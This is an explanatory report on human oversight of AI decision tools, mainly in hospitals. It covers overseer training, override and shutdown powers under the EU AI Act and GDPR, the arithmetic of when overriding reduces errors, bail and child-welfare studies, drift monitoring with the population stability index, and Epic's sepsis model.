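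The software may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with it later did better on quality measures. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could account for the result. Together, these studies make a loss of skill plausible enough to check for, but they don't establish how common it is or how long it lasts.

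### Courses, practice on errors, work without AI and certification

Of these four methods, researchers have tested only one-off courses by giving graduates faulty advice, and the advice misled them. Courses are still a reasonable way to teach facts, such as which patients a tool does not cover, though the next software update can make those facts out of date. Courses that teach people about their own biases have a weaker record. According to Sánchez, gaps in medical knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic errors as biases do, and attempts to train biases away have had inconsistent results. A radiologist might therefore benefit at least as much from an afternoon on unusual bleeds as from one on automation bias.

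Practice on known errors gives people experience that ordinary work supplies too slowly. In the invented hospital, one unflagged scan in 172 contains a bleed. A radiologist who reads 20 unflagged scans a day would see a bleed about once every nine working days, and if she missed it she might never find out. A training set could give her 30 in an afternoon and show her the right answer after each. It would also need plenty of correct outputs, or she would learn to reject everything. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a roughly similar pilot, in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked through a diagnosis exercise with a chatbot. None of the trials above compared people who had practised on errors with people who had not, so the method's effect on real oversight is unknown. Managers can also slip test cases into live work, which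 serves as both monitoring and training.

Periodic work without AI is meant to counter the loss that Budzyń and colleagues reported. Sánchez recommends it but notes that nobody has evaluated its effect on diagnosis. It could also mean missed polyps, since Pedersen's inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with the software and 31.9% before they had it. A radiologist can avoid this risk by writing down her own reading of a scan before she looks at the tool's output. She then practises on every case and the patient still benefits from the tool, though each scan takes longer. A doctor doing a colonoscopy could do the same only by examining the patient twice.

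Sánchez also proposes auditing unaided performance at regular intervals, but says the right frequency and the smallest detectable change are unknown. The detectable change can be estimated for colonoscopy. An auditor would need about 820 unaided examinations before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual 5% significance level. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each over both periods combined. A clinic could pool its doctors' results, but that would not show which of them had declined. The problem is smaller for radiologists, because a hospital can test them on stored scans and include as many bleeds as it likes.

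The value of certifying overseers depends on the test. Suppose a radiologist is tested on 100 of the head-scan tool's outputs, 90 of them correct, as in normal use. She would score 90% by accepting every output without looking at a scan. If half the outputs were wrong, she would score 50% the same way. A useful exam would include many wrong outputs, both false alarms and misses, and give separate scores for right and wrong outputs. It would also have to test radiologists with the tool's output on the screen, given how much worse the English readers did with AI than without it. No trial seems to have tested whether certified overseers catch more errors than uncertified ones. A medical licence shows that a doctor once met a standard in medicine, but not that she knows this tool or has recently worked without it. A certificate for one version of the tool may need renewing when the manufacturer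 releases the next.

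## Override: the power to reject, reverse or stop

A radiologist who recognises a wrong output can protect the patient only if she can do something about it. Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers act. In the European Commission's consolidated text, point (d) covers deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, and disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation, or halting it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

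These powers apply at different moments, and each leaves something uncorrected.

| Power | When it applies | Head-scan example | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to use the system | Before there is an output | The radiologist reads a child's scan without the tool | The tool's errors on other scans |
| Rejecting or editing an output | Before anyone acts on it | She deletes a false alarm from the report | The fault that caused the false alarm |
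| Reversing a decision | After someone has acted on it | She corrects a filed report and recalls a patient | Any harm already done |
| Halting the system | At any time | The clinical safety officer switches the tool off | Wrong outputs already in patients' records |

The radiologist can keep the tool's output from influencing her own reading only by declining to see it, which she cannot do if the software shows its marks as soon as she opens a scan. Rejecting an output is simple when it is a yes or no answer, but harder when it is a whole draft report, because she may correct one error and miss another before signing. Reversal is less useful the sooner other people act on the report. She can amend it in a minute, but nobody can undo an operation that a surgeon has performed because of a false alarm.

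Article 26(2) requires the hospital to give the radiologist authority within the hospital, which Article 14(4) does not do. A manufacturer can supply a working override button to a hospital whose managers discourage anyone from pressing it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

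### Staged release, rollback and fallback

Engineers who practise MLOps override whole versions of a system. They start before anything has gone wrong, by releasing each new version in stages. Suppose the manufacturer issues a new version of the head-scan tool. In a *shadow run*, the new version processes live scans, but nobody in the clinic sees its results. Engineers compare those results with the old version's and with the radiologists' final reports. If the comparison looks good, they let the new version handle a small share of scans, perhaps 10%, and increase the share in steps.

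Shadow runs and staged releases can expose crashes, delays or a jump in false alarms, but they include too few bleeds to show reliably whether a new version misses more of them. The invented hospital does about 830 head scans a month, so a 10% release covers 83 scans, of which about four show bleeding. If the new version missed 20% of bleeds instead of 10%, engineers would expect 0.8 missed bleeds that month instead of 0.4, a difference they could not detect. Even a month's shadow run on every scan would include only about 42 bleeds. To check for missed bleeds, the engineers also need a large set of stored scans with known answers.

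If the new version is faulty, the engineers perform a *rollback*, which returns the system to an earlier version. They need to have kept the old model, its cut-offs and the code that prepares images for it, because an old model may fail on images in a new format. They should also have agreed beforehand what would trigger a rollback and who can order one. After switching back, they confirm that the old version is working and turn to the outputs the faulty version has already issued. In three weeks it would have read about 580 scans, and someone has to find them and decide which a radiologist should read again. The hospital can do this only if it recorded the software version with each output.

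A rollback works only when the new version caused the problem. If a new scanner caused it, the old version may perform just as badly. A hospital may also have no old version to return to. Khan and Saeed point out that many medical products rely on a general-purpose model from another company, which can change the product's behaviour by retraining or altering that model, without any action by the hospital. Such a hospital would need a contract that promises notice of changes and continued access to the earlier version.

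When no version is good enough, the work has to go to a *fallback*, which can be a simpler model, a fixed rule or a manual process. A shut-off switch should therefore stop the system from accepting new cases, finish or cancel those in progress, send the rest to the fallback and tell staff what has happened. It should also preserve the records engineers will need to find the fault.

### Stopping without a tested fallback

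The safe state depends on the task. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but an insulin pump that stops leaves the patient without insulin, so a safer design might return to a preset dose. An AI agent that stops halfway through a task may already have paid a supplier without recording the payment, so whoever takes over could pay again.

The most dangerous way for the head-scan tool to stop is without anyone noticing. A scan has no flag if the tool found it clear or hasn't read it, so staff who are used to working from the flags could mistake a broken tool for a run of clear scans.

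Even an announced stop can overwhelm the people who take over. Under the referral rule described earlier, radiologists read 2,100 of the hospital's 10,000 scans a year, or about six a day. If the tool stops, they have to read all 27 of the day's scans. A hospital that has cut staff to match the lower workload will not have enough readers, and a patient whose scan waits overnight may be harmed as much as one whose scan the tool misread. The remaining radiologists may also be out of practice with straightforward scans. Gaube and colleagues add that people need to understand the situation well enough to take control safely, which is difficult for someone who joins only when the system fails.

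A hospital can test its fallback by switching the tool off on a planned day, with extra radiologists on call, and measuring how long scans wait and whether any go missing when the tool restarts. Without this test, a safety officer who suspects a fault has some evidence of the danger but cannot estimate the disruption from switching the tool off, so she may hesitate for too long.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

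In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, argue that an overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change the system or its effects in a way that matters to the risk.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what she can do and what would follow.
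- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

The first condition rules out what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. The power an overseer needs depends on the system. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a member of a university admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard a program's recommendation and report the problem. The third condition covers attention as well as freedom from pressure. If supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, even a conscientious overseer lacks self-control in this sense.

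Sterz and colleagues base the first three conditions on philosophical accounts of moral responsibility, and summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, is the hardest for a designer to influence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, suggests that motivating and satisfying work may encourage the right intentions, although such work cannot exclude people with conflicting interests.

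These conditions are more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting success. Someone investigating a missed bleed can ask whether the radiologist could have changed the report, knew that the tool was unreliable on that scanner, had time to look and had any reason to let the error pass. But on this account, an overseer has enough knowledge when she knows enough to achieve her aims, so a hospital can't tell in advance whether a radiologist knows enough without measuring how often she corrects the tool's errors and how often she adds her own.

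### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Data-protection law also distinguishes real human involvement from token involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

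The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has quoted European guidance that the human reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 altogether by having an employee approve every output, or by leaving the last step to another company.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case mentioned earlier, the Court of Justice considered a process in which another company took the last step. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

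The Court treated the score itself as the decision because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The lenders' formal freedom to ignore the score did not take SCHUFA's scoring outside Article 22. The court did not specify how often a lender would have to depart from scores before it was no longer relying on them strongly. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, since a lender may have good reasons to follow an accurate score. Article 22 applies in either case, because it protects people from the risks of automated evaluation as well as from inaccurate results.

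### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), a note from the law firm Burges Salmon. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

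The new rules generally let organisations take decisions that fail the test if they inform the person, hear her representations, and let her obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that the ICO describes the change as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

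The ICO interprets the test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making). The reviewer should be trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. She should consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the decision before the organisation applies it to the person. Every decision has to be reviewed this way. An employer that checks one automated rejection in twenty has no meaningful human involvement in the other nineteen, and an engineer's work in designing the system does not count as involvement. The ICO's example of real involvement is a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in record before deciding to issue a warning for lateness.

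In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. Organisations seem to need it, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) recounts earlier ICO advice that reviewers with formal authority should also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If they routinely agree with it and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

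The 2025 Act sets a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An override button that nobody ever pressed could keep a decision out of that category, but it would not amount to meaningful involvement under the general rules.

### When overriding reduces errors

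A reviewer can satisfy all the ICO's criteria and still make decisions worse, since none of them compares her judgement with the system's. The comparison needs three quantities:

- e, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong
- h, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects
- f, the share of right outputs that she spoils

Without her, the error rate is e. With her, it is the wrong outputs she leaves alone plus the right ones she spoils:

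error rate with overseer = e(1 − h) + f(1 − e)

This is lower than e only if f(1 − e) is less than eh, which gives a limit on f:

f < eh / (1 − e)

Put more simply, more than half of her overrides have to be right.

The head-scan tool makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 scans, so e is 10%. Suppose three radiologists review all its outputs in turn.

| Overseer | h | f | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left | Override rate |
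|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Radiologist A | 70% | 5% | 700 | 450 | 750 | 11.5% |
| Radiologist B | 70% | 10% | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 16% |
| Radiologist C | 25% | 10% | 250 | 900 | 1,650 | 11.5% |

With h at 70%, the limit on f is 7.8%. Radiologist A stays below that limit and removes a quarter of the errors. Radiologist B catches as many of the tool's mistakes as A, but adds more errors than she removes because the tool produces nine right outputs for every wrong one. Radiologist C overrides the tool as often as A but leaves more than twice as many errors. A hospital that recorded only override rates would see no difference between A and C. To tell them apart, it would have to establish the right answer for each scan.

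The limit on f tightens as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to spoil.

| Tool's error rate | Errors without an overseer | Highest useful f if h is 70% | Errors left by radiologist A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 17.5% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.8% | 750 |
| 5% | 500 | 3.7% | 625 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.7% | 525 |

Radiologist A stops being useful on this measure once the tool's error rate falls below about 6.7%, even if her skill stays the same. Each upgrade still reduces total errors, but with the best tool she causes most of those that remain. Her h may also fall as errors become rarer and she gets less practice at spotting them.

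The average over all scans hides a large difference between the tool's two answers. Of the 1,400 flagged scans, 950 are false alarms. A radiologist who clears 70% of these removes 665 errors, and she could add at most 450 by dismissing every correct flag, so her overrides of flagged scans reduce total errors whatever the value of f. Of the 8,600 unflagged scans, only 50 contain a bleed. Even if she finds 70% of these, she adds more errors than she removes if she wrongly flags more than about 0.4% of the clear scans.

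### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

An error count gives a missed bleed and a false alarm equal weight. With the earlier costs of 100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, the tool working alone costs the hospital 9,750 a year. We can compare two ways of overriding it, leaving out the radiologist's time for now.

A radiologist who reviews only flagged scans dismisses 665 of the 950 false alarms but also 45 of the 450 real bleeds. Errors fall from 1,000 to 380, but the cost rises to 10,925. To break even, she would have to dismiss 20 false alarms for every real bleed she dismissed, and she dismisses about 15. She should therefore dismiss a flag only when she puts the chance of a bleed below about 4.8%.

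A colleague who reviews only unflagged scans finds 35 of the 50 missed bleeds and raises false alarms on 4% of the clear scans, or 342 of them. Errors rise to 1,307, but the cost falls to 7,960. The first radiologist looks excellent and her colleague harmful when judged by the number of errors, but the reverse is true when they are judged by cost.

Adding the earlier cost of 1 for each of the 8,600 scans the colleague reads raises her total to 16,560, so her work is no longer worthwhile. It could be worthwhile if the hospital sent her only the unflagged scans with the highest risk, as under the referral rule. Whether overriding helps therefore depends on which cases reach the overseer as well as on how well she judges them.

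### Judges who overrode bail recommendations

In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, software predicts whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again if a judge released them before trial. It then recommends release or detention, and the judge can override it for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Overall, they overrode 18%.

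Judges and software cannot be compared directly, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if they had been released. The court assigned cases more or less at random among the judges on a given shift, so lenient judges released the kinds of defendant whom strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used those cases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the software at the same release rate, to avoid mistaking strictness for poor judgement.

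Judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15% of the mean rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random.

The strong and weak judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, much like radiologists A and C, and they had similar years of experience. Angelova and colleagues attribute the gap to how judges used information that the software did not have. Weak judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and reacted to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released fewer of the other defendants who came before them. The drop reached about 12 percentage points, according to NBER's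 *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), while strong judges showed no such reaction.

The results depend on the estimates for detained defendants. Without using the random assignment, and assuming only the best and worst cases, the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several estimation methods, which is somewhat reassuring. Judges also had little chance to learn anything useful. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A doctor who has examined the patient may have much better reasons to disagree with a machine.

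Judges also respond to pressures that have nothing to do with the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. The recommendation itself can add pressure. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation, and found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision, since leniency may be easier to defend if the software also proposed it.

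### Child-welfare workers who caught faulty scores

The evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable to overriding. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that turned its administrative records on a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

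A software fault then gave the model some wrong inputs, including zeros in place of real figures. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the call workers had seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. Social workers later offered services to more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% of those in the second, which suggests that the call workers had recognised real need.

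They did less well with scores that were too high. Except in the highest band, they investigated these cases about as often as those with correct scores. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked that way by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. The workers had heard the call, could look up the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also saw only a score. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

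This fault was unusually easy to catch because the workers could see information that contradicted the score. Workers may have no such information when a model makes a poor prediction from correct records. The study also treats the recalculated score as correct, although that score could also poorly predict what would happen to a child.

Applying the limit on f makes the result look less decisive. Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels. If fewer than about 40% of the mandatory labels were mistaken, most of the overrides rejected labels that the model had calculated correctly. Those overrides may still have been right, because the county expected workers to consider more than the score. But overriding wrong outputs more often than right ones is enough by itself to reduce errors only when at least half of the outputs are wrong.

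The bail and child-welfare studies are compatible. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that child-welfare workers could distinguish some faulty scores from sound ones, but did not compare the workers' decisions with the tool's performance alone. Angelova and colleagues made that comparison for bail judges, who had less useful information of their own.

### Limiting who can override, and on what grounds

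Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every decision-maker, because freedom to override improves the decisions of the best judges and worsens those of most others. A court or hospital that wanted to let only its best people override would have trouble identifying them. The strong judges resembled the weak ones in age, politics and experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The study had an average of about 610 cases per judge, and a radiologist might take years to accumulate that many overrides with known outcomes.

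Another approach is to restrict the overseer's choices. Sterz and colleagues describe research on systems that produce a set of possible answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of including the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the system decides alone; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, the combined decisions were more accurate when people had to stay within the set. However, people cannot choose the right answer if the system has excluded it.

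If a bank stopped its weaker reviewers from overriding the system, or let the system decide alone whenever it produced a single answer, those decisions might count as solely automated under the GDPR or the UK rules. The bank would then have to give its customers safeguards that the law had not required before, even if its decisions had become more accurate.

An organisation could instead let people keep the power to override but require a reason each time, such as a relevant fact that the system did not have. The child-welfare workers often had such facts, and the strong judges seem to have used them well. None of these studies tested such a rule. A weak judge could satisfy it by citing an out-of-state address, so someone would still have to check which reasons predicted outcomes.

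## Monitoring: watching the system and its overseers over time

It takes months of records to learn which reasons for overriding a tool predict outcomes and to find most of the faults that develop slowly in the tool.

### What reviewing single outputs cannot reveal

Suppose the head-scan tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. The invented hospital handles 500 bleeds a year, so the tool now misses 75 of them instead of 50. If ten radiologists share the work, each encounters two or three more missed bleeds a year, assuming they discover the misses. Even if the hospital counted every miss, it would need about 315 bleeds, or seven and a half months of scans, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. In that time, the tool would miss about 16 more bleeds than it would have before.

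Overseers also can't see unequal error rates between groups in a single scan. Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of something overseers have to monitor across many decisions. If 400 of the 500 bleeds occur in patients over 60 and 100 in younger patients, the tool could catch 372 of the older patients' bleeds (93%) and 78 of the younger patients' (78%), and its overall sensitivity would still be 90%. It would miss bleeds in younger patients about three times as often as in older ones. If a group has only ten bleeds a year, one hospital can't distinguish a real difference from chance, so the manufacturer would have to pool figures from many hospitals.

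People can also start using the tool differently even if the tool itself stays the same. The manufacturer may have designed it to move urgent scans up the radiologist's queue, but a busy emergency department might start sending patients home whenever the tool doesn't flag their scans. The error rate would not change, but each missed bleed would do more harm. The hospital might discover this by checking whether patients left before radiologists signed their reports.

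### From the log to retraining or withdrawal

MLOps engineers organise monitoring as a cycle that starts with a log. For each scan, the software records the time, the tool's version, the scanner, the score and whether the tool flagged the scan. The hospital adds the patient's age and sex, the radiologist's reading and, once known, the correct answer. Without the version and the scanner, engineers can't separate the effect of an update from that of a new scanner.

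The engineers then choose a baseline, such as the first three months after the hospital tested the tool on its own patients. If they compared each month only with the month before, a tool that lost half a percentage point of sensitivity every month would never look much worse, although it would lose six points in a year. The tool's performance during the baseline period also has to be satisfactory, since a tool that was poor from the start can still match its baseline.

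The next step, comparison, can cover inputs (patients' ages, image quality, missing data), outputs (the share of scans flagged) and errors. Inputs and outputs are available the same day, but identifying errors requires knowing the correct answers.

An alert needs a limit and a named person to respond. Setting the limit is difficult because every measure fluctuates. One common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74. An alert set at 0.68 might have gone off without any real change in performance. Suppose software checks 20 measures a day, each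 with a 5% chance of a false alert. Staff would receive one false alert a day on average and would soon stop reading them. If the chance were one in 1,000, they would receive about seven a year, but real changes would take longer to trigger an alert.

Diagnosis means finding out what changed. If the share of flagged scans rises from 14% to 17%, the engineers might first check that images still reach the tool in the right format, then break the increase down by scanner, ward, age group and software version. If the whole increase comes from one new scanner, its images probably differ from those in the training data. If it comes from every scanner and the radiologists confirm the extra flags, the hospital may be treating more patients with bleeds, and the tool may be working correctly.

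Depending on the cause, the hospital might correct the image settings, change the cut-off, stop using the tool on one scanner, withdraw it entirely, or ask the manufacturer to retrain it. Retraining on the hospital's own records is risky if nobody rereads unflagged scans, because the records then list missed bleeds as clear and the new model learns to repeat the misses. Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to eliminate such feedback loops or reduce the risk of them as far as possible. A retrained model then goes through a staged release, and monitoring starts again from a new baseline.

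### Correct answers that arrive late or never

A radiologist can confirm within the hour whether a flagged scan shows a bleed. If the system fails to flag a bleed, the hospital may find out only when the patient returns, or never if the patient goes elsewhere. A bank may wait two years to see which borrowers default, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A tool can look better than it is when the correct answer is unknown for some cases. Suppose a tool flags 450 of 500 bleeds and radiologists read only the flagged scans. If only ten of the 50 patients with missed bleeds come back, the hospital counts ten misses instead of 50 and calculates a sensitivity of 98% instead of 90%.

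Reading a random tenth of the unflagged scans, or 860 a year, would remove this bias but leave a lot of uncertainty. The sample would contain about five missed bleeds, which suggests 50 in total, but the true number could plausibly be from 16 to 117. The tool's sensitivity could therefore be from 79% to 97%. The hospital could get a better estimate from the same number of readings by sampling more of the unflagged scans with relatively high scores, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

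The recorded answer may also be wrong. If the radiologist saw the tool's marks before she wrote her report, she may have repeated the tool's mistakes, and a hospital that treats her report as the truth will count those mistakes as correct answers. A second radiologist who sees neither the marks nor the report can give a more independent answer, though the hospital could probably arrange this only for a sample of cases.

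### The population stability index

While they wait for correct answers, engineers can check whether the scores themselves have shifted. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores. It divides the scores into bands and compares each band's current share of cases with its share in the baseline:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

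Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its share has not changed and a positive amount if it has grown or shrunk, because the difference and the logarithm then have the same sign.

Suppose the hospital also uses software that sorts 1,000 patients a month into low, medium and high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Risk band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
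|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | +0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| High | 10% | 15% | +0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |
| PSI | | | | | about 0.05 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change. A PSI of 0.05 would therefore trigger no alert, even though the high-risk band has grown by half and the nurses who respond to it must see 150 patients a month instead of 100. If the high-risk band doubled to 20%, with the medium band unchanged and the low band at 60%, the PSI would still be only about 0.085.

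The customary limits also do not vary with the number of cases. With three bands, 1,000 patients and a much larger baseline, the index would exceed 0.006 by chance in only about one month in 20, so a value of 0.05 is almost certainly a real shift. With 50 patients, it would exceed roughly 0.12 by chance just as often.

The PSI's biggest limitation is that it does not measure whether the scores are right. The index would be zero if the software put the usual number of patients in each band but chose the wrong ones, and it would rise if a bad flu season brought in sicker patients, even if the software scored them all correctly. Because it combines all bands and patients into one number, it also doesn't show which bands have gained or lost patients, and a shift among younger patients can cancel out an opposite shift among older ones.

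Other measures can fill some of these gaps. The hospital can set a separate limit for the high-risk band, since that band determines the nurses' workload. It can calculate the same index for inputs such as age, or track how often a blood test is missing. When the correct answers arrive, it can check sensitivity, false alarms and calibration for each group of patients.

### Epic's sepsis model from 2018 to 2026

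Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. In the outside evaluation described earlier, which Wong and others published in 2021, the model missed two sepsis patients and raised about seven false alarms for each patient it caught. Its AUC was 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating AI in health care, describes as far below the advertised performance. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The same product was worse than guessing in one evaluation and fairly good in another, so a hospital could not rely on someone else's figure.

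Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients. The new version did better at all four systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

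The researchers then found the score at which the new version would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even though both had tuned the model locally. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. If those patients count as missed, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42% (see the last row of the table).

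The study's method of identifying sepsis was also imperfect. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do that, so a false alarm could be recorded as a confirmed case. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was not large. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

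Epic reported that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some of the latter may have checked that it worked for their patients. But its continued use four years after a prominent study found it poor, and almost three years after its replacement came out, suggests that publishing a bad result is not enough to get hospitals to act on it.

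### How many hospitals check their tools

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a US government-funded survey of hospitals about these checks. The 2024 figures cover 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
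| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Almost no hospitals said they did no checks. Most of those that did not answer yes said they did not know, although the respondent was meant to be the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. A hospital may well run checks that this person has not heard of, but that would suggest the results are not widely shared.

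Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that checked them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Larger hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were more likely to report local checks.

These figures probably overstate effective monitoring. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only 51% of those invited replied, although Chang and colleagues weighted the results to adjust for non-response. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which draws on the same survey programme, explains that the questions covered checks using data from the hospital "or health system". A small hospital could therefore answer yes because its parent organisation had tested the model elsewhere, and the Epic results show that such a test may reveal little about the hospital's own patients.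 The survey also does not distinguish daily checks from annual ones.

Hospitals are adopting tools that are harder to monitor with these methods. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), 77% of hospitals reported using generative AI in 2025, most commonly to draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. A drafted note has no risk score, so a hospital can't calculate a PSI for it in the usual way. Someone would have to compare a sample of notes with the recordings and count omissions and invented details.

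### Logs and monitoring duties under the AI Act

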